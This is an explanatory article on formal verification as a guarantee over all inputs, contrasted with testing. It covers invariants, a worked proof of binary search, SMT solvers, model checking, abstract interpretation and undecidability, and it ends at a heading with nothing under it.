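# Formal verification as testing over infinitely many inputs: what it guarantees and what it assumes

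## What a test shows and what a proof shows

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, a chip design or a communication protocol has a precisely stated property. Engineers use it mainly where a failure would be very expensive or would kill people, as in flight control, railway signalling and cryptography. Testing, the usual way to gain confidence in software, means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. A passing test covers only the input tried, while a proof can cover all inputs, including those nobody thought of, even when there are infinitely many.

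The verification company Galois, in *Formal methods + AI*, calls formal verification "testing over infinite scenarios". The phrase is loose, since nobody runs the system infinitely many times. A person or a program reasons about a mathematical description of the system, and the conclusion holds for whatever fits that description. The guarantee therefore depends on the description matching the real system, the stated property being the one people care about, and the reasoning being free of mistakes.

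### A search in a sorted array

Binary search is short enough to print in full but easy to get wrong. It looks for a key in a sorted array (a numbered row of values in ascending order) roughly as a person looks for a name in a phone book. It checks the middle value, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats with the other half.

```
search(a, key):
    lo = 0
    hi = length(a) - 1
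    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) / 2      // rounding down
        if a[mid] < key:
            lo = mid + 1
        else if a[mid] > key:
            hi = mid - 1
        else:
            return mid
    return -1
```

Suppose a binary search program looks for 12 in the array 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, with positions counted from 0. The bounds lo and hi start at 0 and 4, so the midpoint is 2. The value there is 8, which is too small, so lo moves up to 3. The next midpoint, rounded down, is 3. The value there is 12, so the program returns 3. An array of a million entries takes at most 20 rounds.

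Given an array in ascending order and a key, the search must stop and return a position where the key occurs, or −1 if the key is not in the array.

### Why nobody can try everything

A tester can sometimes try every possible input. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second finishes in under five seconds. In *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, the computer scientist John Regehr counts such a run as formal verification, a proof by exhaustion.

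Even binary search has too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose that lo and hi, the two inputs to the line that computes the midpoint, are non-negative 32-bit integers with lo no greater than hi. There are about 2^61 such pairs, or 2.3 × 10^18, and testing that line on all of them at a billion tests a second would take about 73 years. Testing the whole search also means varying the array, and there are about 6 × 10^89 different sorted arrays of just ten 32-bit numbers.

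Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the same calculation for a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers on a computer at his university. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion a second, it would now take about seven months. Faster or more machines can therefore make it feasible to test even a very large finite set of inputs, but they can never exhaust an unbounded one. Binary search, for example, is meant to work on arrays of any length, so even a tester who had tried every array of up to ten entries would still have all the longer ones left.

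Dijkstra argued that a multiplier must be correct for all inputs, even though it will perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications before it is scrapped, because nobody knows in advance which ones. A programmer who writes "the product of x and y" wants to think about the product without knowing the numbers, and can do so only if the circuit is right for all of them. Testing a sample of inputs without looking inside the circuit cannot establish that, so Dijkstra concluded that the checker has to reason from the circuit's structure.

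Tests can still be part of such an argument. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the software writer Hillel Wayne describes dividing the inputs into classes, proving that a program that is right on one member of a class is right on all of them, and then testing one member of each. An example in Gurfinkel's *Last Lecture* (2017) shows why the proof is essential. A small function branches on whether x is above 8 and on whether x is below 5, so the inputs 9, 4 and 7 take it down every possible path. Without a further argument, those runs establish the function's results only for those three inputs, not for x = 10.

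### What a clean test run does support

Testing does give evidence about untried inputs, of a statistical kind. Suppose that in real use a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and that a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source as real use. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be an odd piece of luck. To turn this into a bound, set the chance at 5% and solve for p:

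(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With n failure-free tests, then, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to fellow surgeons who were tempted to read a complication rate of zero as proof of a safe operation. They gave it for n above 30.

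A million tests without a failure put the failure rate below three in a million. That is reassuring for many purposes, but a service that runs a hundred million searches a day could still have 300 failures a day.

The bound falls only in inverse proportion to the number of tests, so testing is impractical for very strict targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that reads ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. That allows failure on about 2.8 × 10^-15 of its inputs, and by the 3/n rule, showing this would take around 10^15 clean tests. Butler and Finelli calculate that such a system would run for 10^10 hours on average, more than 1.1 million years, before failing once. With 10,000 copies tested at the same time, the first failure would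 still take 114 years on average.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them. An observer who begins with no opinion and watches a program run for some hours without failure should give even odds that it will run as long again. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

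All these figures assume that the test inputs are representative of actual use. The failure rate p depends on the source of inputs as well as the program, so it can change even if the program doesn't. A million searches without a failure in arrays of a few thousand entries give no bound on the failure rate for an array of 1.5 billion entries, where lo + hi can overflow a 32-bit integer. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment to another.

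The 3/n bound does not hold against an adversary who chooses the inputs. Gurfinkel's slides contain a program that runs a certain block of code only if hash(x) equals 10, where a hash is a function that scrambles its input into a number. If the hash spreads its results evenly over 32 bits, a million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of entering the block. A bug inside it would hardly ever affect a user who sends random inputs, and the bound would hold for that user. But an attacker who has worked out one suitable x can send it every time, making the failure rate 100%. More random tests lower the bound for the random user but do not limit the attacker. A proof about every x does not depend on how the inputs are distributed, so it also holds for any x the attacker chooses. It does not cover attacks that fall outside its definition of an input, such as overheating the processor.

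### The form of the guarantee

Proofs need stricter vocabulary than tests do. A *behaviour* is one complete run of a system, that is, the sequence of states it passes through for a given input and environment. In the example above it runs from lo = 0 and hi = 4, through lo = 3 and hi = 4, to the return of 3. The *requirement* is what people want, stated informally, like the sentence about keys and positions. The *specification* is a formal statement of the property that the proof establishes. For binary search it could read:

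For every array a in ascending order and every key k, the search stops and returns a result r such that either r is a position in a and a[r] = k, or r = −1 and k is not in a.

The proof is about a *model*, a mathematical description of the system. In a simple model of binary search, lo and hi are whole numbers of unlimited size, and the array is a list of values. An *assumption* is a condition on the inputs, the machine or the surroundings that the proof takes as given. Two assumptions here are that the array is in order and that no other program writes to it during the search. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. It normally includes the processor, the program that checked the proof, and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions.

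Put together, the guarantee always has the same form:

Under assumptions A, every behaviour of model M satisfies specification S.

A proof shows that every behaviour of M that obeys A also satisfies S, which sampling cannot show. The proof can be finite even when there are infinitely many behaviours. For binary search, it relies on a fact about lo and hi that each round of the loop preserves. A single behaviour of M that obeys A and violates S is a counterexample that refutes the whole claim.

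Each letter in the formula limits what the claim guarantees. Littlewood and Strigini stress the limit set by M, since a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real product may differ. They add that if a proof turns out to contain an error, the true failure rate could be anywhere from very low to very high. Dijkstra responded to the objection that real computers lack perfect arithmetic by saying that a proof about an ideal machine naturally guarantees nothing about an imperfect one. He proposed writing the needed properties of the machine into the proof as explicit conditions.

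The specification S can leave out even the requirement that the program finish. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) proved a theorem about a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, and while y is no greater than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The theorem states that on completion x = r + y × q, and r is less than y. It has no precondition, so it covers y = 0, where the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever. The theorem is still true because Hoare's rules describe a program's results only if it finishes, and he pointed out that they give no basis for proving that it does. Computer scientists now call this kind of result partial correctness, and they call it total correctness when there is also a proof that the program stops.

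A failed proof attempt is also weaker evidence of a bug than a failed test. A failed test shows that the program gave a wrong result, if the test's expected answer is right, while a failed proof may only be missing a step. Wayne wrote a function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to return the element before x in a list. Dafny reported a real bug, a read outside the list when x comes first. After the fix, it reported another such read for an empty list, although the list cannot be empty once the function has found x. The programmer had to give the prover a hint to exclude that case.

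### Verification, validation and generated tests

*Verification* compares the system with its specification, while *validation* compares the specification with what people need. In the array 4, 7, 7, 7, 9, the search for 7 returns position 2. This result passes verification because the specification above allows the position of any 7, but the specification fails validation if the caller needs the first one.

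A teaching example on Galois's page *formal methods* shows the gap between meeting a specification and being correct. In the example, a component must shut a reactor down if the temperature leaves a safe range. The code accepts any reading below 2200 as valid and rejects the rest, and its formal contract states the same condition. A tool can prove that the two agree for every integer, and Galois concludes that the function is correct for all temperature values. But the contract has no lower limit, so the code would accept a reading of minus 30,000 degrees from a broken sensor. If low readings can also be unsafe, or can signal a broken sensor, the specification is wrong, and checking the code against it cannot reveal the error.

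Some kinds of testing resemble proof because they use very large numbers of inputs. In *fuzzing*, a program runs on many generated inputs while the tester watches for crashes. A fuzzer could run binary search on millions of random arrays and detect a read outside the array if that read caused a crash, but it would not detect a wrong position returned without a crash. *Property-based testing* can catch such errors because it checks a stated property on every generated input. That property can be the same specification a proof would use, in which case the only difference is that the test checks it on the inputs the generator happened to produce, while the proof covers all inputs of the model.

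According to Galois, fuzzing and related techniques are for finding as many bugs as possible, while heavier methods are for proving that a well-specified class of bugs is absent. Wayne and Galois disagree about how much a little verification helps. Wayne says verification tends to be all or nothing, whereas even a little testing may find a real bug. Galois, which sells verification services, recommends starting with a few contracts in the code and expects some value from those alone. Neither offers measurements, but Wayne's own example counts against his view. The first error Dafny reported was a real bug in a function of a few lines, and Dafny checks that every read stays inside the list even if the programmer has written no specification.

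### Where the idea came from

The idea of proving programs correct is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Turing presented *Checking a large routine* (1949) in Cambridge on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer. His text, reproduced in Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021), compares the task to checking a long addition, which is much easier if somebody has written down the total of each column. Turing wanted the programmer to write down assertions about the states the machine can reach, so that a checker could confirm them one by one and in any order. He did this for a routine that computes factorials by addition alone, and used a quantity that shrinks at every step to show that the routine stops. He also noted that the answer has to stay below 2^40, a condition he had ignored. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*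 has since proved the routine again with the verification tool Why3. Floyd, in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart and argued by induction on the number of steps, crediting the underlying ideas to Perlis and Gorn. Two years later Hoare applied the method to program text instead of flowcharts. He wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P holds before program Q runs, R holds when it finishes. This is the general form of the guarantee, with P as the assumption and R as the specification. The first version of Dijkstra's notes dates from the same year. His multiplier example led him to the famous statement that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

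### When a proof could stand in for tests

Regehr calls it absurd to think that anyone could do without tests, though Dijkstra's sentence, taken literally, might suggest that a verified program needs none. Regehr names four conditions under which a proof could replace some tests: people must have grounds to trust the verification tool, to trust the specification, and to believe that the specification captures every property they care about, and they must trust the unverified layers, such as the compiler and the operating system.

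Regehr gives the example of a robot whose software provably obeys Asimov's law against harming humans. If the software is compiled with a faulty compiler, or the robot's camera cannot reliably recognise a human being, the robot will break the law while the proof remains valid. The real strength of testing is that a test of the whole robot exercises the compiler, the processor and the camera together, without anyone having to list them first. This is why so few situations meet all four conditions. Regehr thinks the specification needs testing too, because formal specifications are often complicated and people debug them in much the same way as code.

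He nevertheless expected proofs to displace some tests in the long run, more because of cost than quality. Once a team has produced the first proof, checking it again after each change should be fairly cheap. He had heard of something close to this at Centaur, a maker of x86 processors, where a nightly verification run had essentially replaced testing in many developers' daily work. If a change to the design broke the proof, the developer had to fix it.

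## How one argument covers infinitely many cases

A finite proof covers infinitely many inputs or states by treating many of them as one case. The oldest such argument is induction, done by hand. More automatic methods search over formulas or whole sets of states.

### Invariants

Loops are the main obstacle to a finite argument about a program, because the number of passes can depend on the input and may have no upper limit. An invariant gets round this. It is a statement that is true when the loop begins and that every pass preserves, so it is true after one pass, after two, and after any other number. Hoare put the idea into a rule:

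If P ∧ B {S} P, then P {while B do S} ¬B ∧ P.

Here B is the loop condition, S is the loop body and P is the invariant. The signs ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". To use the rule, a person proves that if P and B hold before a single pass through the body, P holds after it. The rule then establishes that when the whole loop ends, P still holds and B is false.

In Hoare's program for division by repeated subtraction, the invariant is x = r + y × q, where r is the remainder so far and q the quotient so far. It holds at the start, where r = x and q = 0. Each pass through the loop changes the right-hand side to (r − y) + y × (1 + q), which equals r + y × q. When the loop ends, y ≤ r is false, so r is less than y, which completes the proof. The formal version takes twelve lines, and Hoare called it "excessively tedious", like all formal proofs.

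An invariant can be true but too weak to prove the specification. Gurfinkel gives the example of a loop that multiplies n by m through repeated addition, where n ≥ 0. It starts with p = 0 and x = 0, and while x < n, it adds 1 to x and m to p. The statement p = x × m is true throughout, but when the loop ends, it shows only that p = x × m for some x ≥ n, and the goal was p = n × m. Adding x ≤ n to the invariant completes the proof, since x must then equal n when the loop ends. So an invariant must hold at the start, be preserved by each pass, and, together with the exit condition, imply the specification.

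### Binary search, proved

The same three checks prove the binary search printed earlier. As in the simple model described there, lo and hi are whole numbers of unlimited size (fixed-size machine integers need a separate argument). The invariant is:

If the key is in the array, it is at some position from lo to hi.

Norvell's *Binary Search* (2020) describes this as trapping the target between two indices. The proof must also show that lo never drops below 0 and hi never exceeds the last position, so that the program never reads outside the array.

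At the start, lo is 0 and hi is the last position, so the interval is the whole array. The invariant is trivially true here, because it requires only that the key be in the interval if it is in the array.

On any pass that begins with the invariant true and lo ≤ hi, the midpoint, rounded down, lies between lo and hi inclusive. If a[mid] is less than the key, so is every value before it, because the array is in ascending order. The key, if present, must therefore be at a position from mid + 1 to hi, which is the interval left after the program sets lo to mid + 1. If a[mid] is greater than the key, the symmetric argument applies to hi. Otherwise, a[mid] equals the key and the program correctly returns mid.

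The loop can otherwise end only when lo exceeds hi. By the invariant, if the key is in the array, it is at a position from lo to hi. There are no such positions, so the key is not in the array and −1 is the right answer. UBC Computer Science's *Binary Search* gives the same proof for these inclusive bounds.

So far we have proved only partial correctness, and we still need to prove that the search stops. The size of the interval, hi − lo + 1, is a whole number that is never negative. Every pass that does not return removes at least position mid from the interval, so the size falls each time. It cannot keep falling forever without going below zero, so the search must stop. Computer scientists call a quantity used this way a *variant*. Each pass that does not return leaves at most half the interval, so a million entries need at most 20 passes.

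The argument doesn't depend on the array's length or on any particular value in it, so it covers sorted arrays of every length, whatever values they hold. It uses the fact that the array is sorted only in the step that discards half of the interval. Without that assumption, the step is invalid and the program can return the wrong answer. In a search for 12 in the array 12, 2, 8, the program compares 12 with 2, discards 2 and everything before it, compares 12 with 8, and returns −1, even though 12 is in the array.

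The proof uses nothing about mid except that it lies between lo and hi. Bertrand Meyer, who works through a similar proof in an article for Communications of the ACM, points out that any rule for choosing the midpoint works if it stays within such limits. Halving is needed only for the figure of 20 rounds. Always choosing the first position in the interval gives a left-to-right scan, which is slow but correct by the same proof.

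Meyer concedes that the invariant seems to come from nowhere. He advises developing the loop and the invariant together, so that each assignment in the body is there because the invariant requires it. Once the invariant is written, a program can complete the proof. In Meyer's example, the verifier AutoProof works from the program text and its annotations, without running the search.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

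Each step of that proof is a small logical claim, and an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can check many such claims automatically. The solver takes a formula and searches for values of its variables that make it true. The "theories" define what symbols such as + and ≤ mean. To prove a claim, the user gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values make the negation true, the claim has no counterexample.

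The binary search proof relied on the fact that the midpoint lies between lo and hi. To check it, a verifier would ask for whole numbers lo, hi and mid that satisfy all three of these lines:

lo ≤ hi

2 × mid ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2 × mid + 1

mid < lo or mid > hi

The second line defines mid as half of lo + hi, rounded down. The third negates the claim. Suppose first that mid < lo. These are whole numbers, so mid is at most lo − 1, and 2 × mid + 1 is at most 2 × lo − 1. By the second line, lo + hi is then at most 2 × lo − 1, so hi is at most lo − 1, which contradicts the first line. Suppose instead that mid > hi. Then 2 × mid is at least 2 × hi + 2, and so is lo + hi. That makes lo at least hi + 2, which also contradicts the first line. The answer is therefore "unsatisfiable", and a few lines of algebra cover infinitely many triples of numbers.

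The choice of theory matters because lo = 0, hi = 0 and mid = −0.5 would satisfy all three lines if the variables could be fractions.

A satisfiable query gives the programmer a concrete case to examine. Suppose the programmer had written lo = mid instead of lo = mid + 1, a common slip. The invariant would still hold, because the interval would still contain the key if the array does, but the variant would fail because the interval might not shrink. A solver checking for a case where the new interval is no smaller than the old one can return lo = 3, hi = 4, mid = 3. In the earlier array 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, a search for 16 reaches this case and loops forever. The earlier search for 12 still succeeds, so testing with that example alone would miss the bug.

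In the basic design described in Barrett and Tinelli's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, the solver combines two programs: a SAT solver handles the "and", "or" and "not", and a theory solver handles the arithmetic. The SAT solver treats mid < lo and mid > hi only as statements that can be true or false. It has to make at least one of them true to satisfy the third line, so it tries the first. The theory solver finds that mid < lo conflicts with the other lines and adds a condition that forbids this combination. The SAT solver then tries mid > hi, and the same thing happens. No combinations remain, so the formula is unsatisfiable. De Moura and Bjørner's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2011) explains that this exchange always ends because a formula contains finitely many such statements, so there are only finitely many conditions to add.

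That assumes the theory solver can always settle its part. For linear arithmetic over the integers, where variables can be multiplied only by constants, there is a method that always gives the right answer. Barrett and Tinelli note that no such method exists once variables can multiply each other, even for formulas without "for all" or "there exists". Hoare's invariant for division contains y × q, so a solver may fail on it, although the algebra is easy for a person. The solver Z3 can therefore return "unknown" instead of "sat" or "unsat". According to Mintlify's *SMT Solving*, it does so when it cannot determine satisfiability, for example because of a time limit.

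Verifiers such as Dafny generate these queries from the annotated program. According to a tutorial from LEAP at Chapman, when Dafny enters a loop, it discards everything it had established about the variables that the loop changes. The invariant must include any facts about them that the proof needs, so the programmer has to write down even obvious ones, such as that lo is at least 0.

### Exploring every state

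A model checker does not need the user to supply an invariant. In its simplest form, it starts from the initial states of a finite model, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats until it finds no new states.

Suppose a traffic light controller stores its phase in three bits, as a number from 0 to 7. Phase 0 is green, 1 is amber and 2 is red. From phase 2 the controller returns to 0, and from any other phase it adds 1, with 7 followed by 0. Phase 5 would light green and red together, so the claim to prove is that the phase is never 5. The light runs indefinitely, so no test can cover the whole run. But a search for every phase the controller can reach starts with the set {0}, grows to {0, 1} and then {0, 1, 2}, and the next step adds nothing. The controller therefore never leaves those three phases and never reaches phase 5.

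Each extra bit of memory can double the number of states. Gutmann, in *Verification Techniques*, cites a model with 2^87 states that would have taken 10^12 years to search. Its analysts merged equivalent states, removed information they considered irrelevant, and checked parts of the system separately, which left six searches of about 100,000 states each. Gutmann warns that such simplifications can introduce errors, since the parts may interact. The analysts who verified the Viper processor treated its arithmetic unit as eight 4-bit slices because they could not handle all 32 bits at once. Another part of the proof assumed a single 32-bit unit, and nobody could firmly conclude that the two matched. A search that runs out of memory before it is complete shows only that the states it visited were fine, just as a series of passed tests covers only the cases tested.

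A formula can stand for a large set of states without listing them. "The phase is at most 2" describes three states. "x is at most a billion", where x is a non-negative integer, is hardly longer and describes a billion and one. Symbolic model checkers use this to represent the whole system with two formulas, I and Tr. I is true of the initial states, and Tr is true of a pair of states if the system can go from the first to the second in one step. For the traffic light, I is "phase = 0", and Tr relates 2 to 0, 7 to 0 and every other phase to the next number up.

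*Bounded model checking* joins copies of Tr into a chain and gives the result to a solver. With P for the claimed property and s₀, s₁ and so on for successive states, the query is:

I(s₀) ∧ Tr(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Tr(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

A solution is a complete run of k steps that ends in a violation. If no length from 0 to k has a solution, no run violates P within its first k steps. This is much stronger than testing because the query covers every initial state and every choice of inputs, but it doesn't cover step k + 1. For example, a program might start with x = 0 and add 1 while x is below 100. If P is the false claim that x never reaches 100, the check finds no violation with any bound up to 99 and finds one with a bound of 100.

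In a finite model, a bounded check is a proof if the bound is large enough. The traffic light has eight states, so every state it can reach is at most seven steps from the start. If a check of all runs up to seven steps finds no bad state, then no run of any length contains one. For a model with 2^87 states, the same reasoning gives a bound of 2^87 − 1 steps, which is too many to check.

### From bounded runs to all runs

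Induction removes the bound, but a true claim may be too weak to prove by induction alone. "The phase is not 5" is true in every reachable state of the traffic light, but the induction step fails because phase 4 satisfies the claim and phase 5 comes next. The controller never reaches phase 4, but the induction step must cover every state that satisfies the claim, reachable or not. One remedy is to prove a stronger claim. "The phase is at most 2" is true at the start, every step preserves it, and it rules out phase 5.

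The other remedy, *k-induction*, leaves the claim unchanged but considers more of the preceding states. Barrett and Tinelli describe it as two kinds of query. The first is an ordinary bounded check up to step k. The second checks whether k + 1 consecutive states, starting from any state, can all satisfy P and be followed by one that does not. For the traffic light, k = 0 fails because of the sequence 4, 5, and k = 1 fails because of 3, 4, 5. A failure at k = 2 would need a phase before 3. Only phase 2 could lead to 3 by adding 1, but the controller sends phase 2 back to 0, so no such sequence exists. The bounded check shows that the phases at steps 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 2, which completes the proof.

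Together, the two checks cover runs of every length. If a run reached phase 5, there would be a first step at which it did so. The bounded check rules out steps 0 to 2, so at least three good states would come directly before the bad one. The second query rules out any such sequence.

Looking further back does not always work. If the controller could wait in phase 4 for any length of time before moving to 5, the sequence 4, 4, 4, …, 5 would make the induction step fail for every k, even though phase 4 is unreachable. Requiring all states in the sequence to be different solves this for finite models, because a shortest route to a bad state never visits the same state twice.

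Many programs have no finite model. One way to use a model checker on them is *predicate abstraction*, which discards the variables' values and records only whether certain statements about them are true. De Moura and Bjørner illustrate it with a loop that handles requests, and Gurfinkel uses nearly the same one. On each pass, the program takes a lock, copies the variable count into old_count, and fetches the next request. If there is one, the program releases the lock and adds 1 to count. It repeats the loop if count and old_count differ. The property to check is that the program always holds the lock when it leaves the loop.

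The value of count can grow without limit, but the only relevant fact about it is whether it equals old_count. That fact and whether the program holds the lock give four abstract states at each line of the program. An SMT solver works out how each statement changes these states. For instance, it proves that if count equals old_count, then count + 1 does not. In the abstract program, whenever the loop releases the lock, it also makes the two variables differ, so it repeats. The program can therefore leave the loop only on a pass where it kept the lock.

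If the abstract program tracked only the lock, it could release the lock and leave the loop straight away, which the real program cannot do. The model checker would report this path as a counterexample. A solver can check the path against the real program and find that no actual values produce it, which shows that the counterexample is spurious. The tool then adds a statement about the variables that rules the path out, such as "count equals old_count", and searches again.

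### Intervals in place of values

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, discards detail systematically. It runs the program on descriptions of sets of values, chosen so that they always include every value that can occur. *Basic Concepts of Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2004) uses the counting program above as its example, in which x starts at 0 and increases by 1 while it is below 100.

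Let the description be an interval that contains every value x can have when the program tests its loop condition. It starts as [0, 0]. For each pass, the analysis keeps the part of the interval below 100, adds 1 to both ends, and enlarges the result to include the starting value 0. This gives [0, 1], then [0, 2], and after a hundred passes [0, 100], where it stops changing. The analysis takes about as many passes as running the program, and it would never finish if the loop had no exit.

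The Cousots therefore add a step called *widening*, which deliberately overshoots. If a bound is still moving, the analysis pushes it out to the next value on a short fixed list, here −∞, −1, 0, 1 and +∞. The interval goes from [0, 0] to [0, 1] and then, since the next upper bound would be 2, to [0, +∞]. One more pass gives [0, 100], which lies inside [0, +∞], so [0, +∞] must contain every value x can reach, along with many it can't. *Narrowing* then recovers some precision by replacing the infinite bound with the 100 from the last pass. A further pass returns [0, 100] unchanged. The calculation would take the same few steps if the loop counted to a billion.

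The statement "x is between 0 and 100" is an invariant in the sense of Hoare's rule, because it holds at the start and every pass through the loop preserves it. The analysis found it automatically. When the loop ends, x is at least 100, so the invariant implies that its final value is exactly 100.

Interval analysis can raise false alarms. If x lies in [0, 100], the analysis calculates the range of x − x from the smallest and largest possible values on each side, and arrives at [−100, 100]. The true value is always 0, but an interval does not record that both sides of the subtraction are the same number. If the program divides by x − x + 1, the analysis puts the divisor in [−99, 101], which includes 0, and warns of a division by zero that can never happen. The same problem arises in the more common case where a program copies x into y and later subtracts one from the other. A richer description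 that also tracks the differences between variables would remove the alarm but require more computation. Cousot and Cousot describe this as a general tradeoff, in which coarser descriptions take less computation but allow fewer questions to be answered precisely.

Losing some precision can be worthwhile when the description suits the software well. The course slides *Abstract Interpretation* present the analyser Astrée as the method's success story, because it proves that Airbus flight-control software is free of certain bugs. Some neural network verifiers also pass intervals from layer to layer and lose precision in much the same way.

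### Sound, complete and unknown

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if it can establish every true claim in its scope. The interval analysis is sound because its intervals include every value that can occur. It is incomplete because it cannot establish that x − x + 1 is never 0. Frama-C's *Verifying the termination of programs with value analysis option -obviously-terminates* (2012) describes a tool for C programs that is also sound but incomplete. Any program it diagnoses as terminating always terminates, but it may give no answer for some programs that do terminate. The type checker in an ordinary compiler is incomplete in a similar way, because it rejects some harmless programs.

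A verifier therefore needs three possible results: proved, refuted by a counterexample, and unknown. An alarm from the interval analysis belongs under "unknown" until somebody finds an actual run that triggers it. So does a clean bounded check, unless the bound is known to be large enough. The methods arrive at "unknown" for different reasons:

| Method | Runs covered by a successful check | Usual reason for "unknown" |
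|---|---|---|
| Invariant checked by a solver | All | The invariant is too weak, or the arithmetic is too hard |
| Search of all states | All runs of a finite model | The search runs out of memory or time |
| Bounded model checking | The first k steps of every run | A violation could lie beyond step k |
| k-induction | All | Unreachable states lead to a violation |
| Abstract interpretation | All | The description is too coarse |

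Any verifier that always finishes and is never wrong must answer "unknown" for some programs. The proof goes back to Turing, and Cousot's *What is static analysis by abstract interpretation?* gives a short version. Suppose a checker always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program terminates. Then we can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, loops forever if the answer is "terminates", and stops if the answer is "does not terminate". The checker is wrong about this program whichever answer it gives, so no such checker can exist.

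Rice's theorem extends this from termination to nearly everything else people want to know about a program's results. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

For example, suppose a checker could always decide whether a program returns 0 for every input. Given any program Q that takes no input, we can write a second program that ignores its own input, runs Q, and then returns 0. The second program returns 0 for every input exactly when Q terminates. The checker could therefore also decide whether any such Q terminates, which is impossible.

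It follows that no verifier can be automatic, always finish, and be both sound and complete for all programs. The *Abstract Interpretation* slides classify methods by which of these properties they lack. Model checking is not general, since it needs a finite model. Theorem proving is not automatic, since people have to supply the invariants, and abstract interpretation is not complete. Theorem proving is not complete either, although the slides list it as complete. In any sound proof system whose proofs a machine can check, some true claims about whether programs terminate have no proof. Otherwise, a computer could generate all possible proofs until it found one that settled whether a given program terminates, and no checker can do that for every program.

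Strictly speaking, these theorems are about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a model checker could in principle visit them all. But one kilobyte of memory alone has 2^8192 possible states, too many to visit in practice.

### The objection from undecidability

Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko argued in an article that "in contrast to popular belief, proving termination is not always impossible", although some people conclude that verification is hopeless. Moshe Vardi recalls in Communications of the ACM that unsolvability seemed to him "an insurmountable wall" when he first met it as a graduate student, and that their article struck him years later.

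The objection goes further than the theorems, which show only that no single method gets every program right. An engineer usually needs a proof about one program, and the theorems do not rule that out for any particular program. For example, a few sentences were enough to prove that the binary search above terminates. The theorems also allow a tool to be both automatic and sound if it may answer "unknown". Its usefulness then depends on how often it gives that answer on programs that people actually write, which we can find out by trying it. Termination provers have done well enough to handle moderately sized Windows device drivers.

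Some individual programs may still be too hard to verify. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. That program runs forever only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so proving that it never stops would prove the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Engineers can usually avoid such problems because they write the program themselves. They can choose loops with an obvious variant and arithmetic that a solver can decide, and if a proof fails, they can often change the code until the proof succeeds.

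From the start, Hoare expected program proving to be difficult even for very able programmers and perhaps to suit only quite simple designs. He wrote that reliability comes "only at the price of simplicity". Even with solvers, verification can take a very large amount of human work. De Moura and Bjørner report that Microsoft estimated around 60 programmer-years to verify its Hyper-Visor, an operating-system layer of about 100,000 lines, or roughly 1,700 lines per person per year.

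The product can suffer too. According to Gutmann, the verifiers usually drove the design of the high-security operating-system kernels of the 1980s. When their tools could not handle part of a kernel, the developers had to redesign that part, and paper after paper reported poor performance. The tools were much weaker than current ones, so these cases are weak evidence of how much a redesign would harm a product today. Even then, the developers of the VAX VMM security kernel put performance first and changed a tool if it failed. They aimed for A1, the US government's highest security class, which required a formal specification, but were prepared to settle for the lower class B3 wherever A1 would have slowed the system down too much.

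## Which kinds of flaw can be ruled out

The effort a proof takes depends largely on the property being proved. For example, proving that a program never reads outside its arrays is usually much easier than proving that every answer it gives is right. Many projects therefore target one kind of flaw at a time, and Galois promotes formal verification as "allowing for entire categories of flaws to be eliminated". Eliminating a category means defining a kind of flaw and proving that the model is free of it on every input. The program may still have other kinds of flaws.

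### One program or every program

The phrase can stand for two claims of very different reach:

- Program p is free of the flaw on every input.
- Every program that a language or checker L accepts is free of the flaw on every input.

The binary search proof covers a single program, so anyone who edits that program has to check the proof again. The same is true of the security proofs in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which cover the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. For a claim about a language, the designers need only one argument, which then covers every program that compiles, including those nobody has written yet.

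*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) compares software to a room full of bugs. A language that refuses to compile certain programs raises the floor under all software, while a proof about particular code pushes in a wall. The language can enforce only rules that every program should follow, such as never reading memory it has already freed. For a rule specific to one program, such as "Every voter can only vote once", somebody has to write the rule down and prove that the program follows it.

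### The main categories

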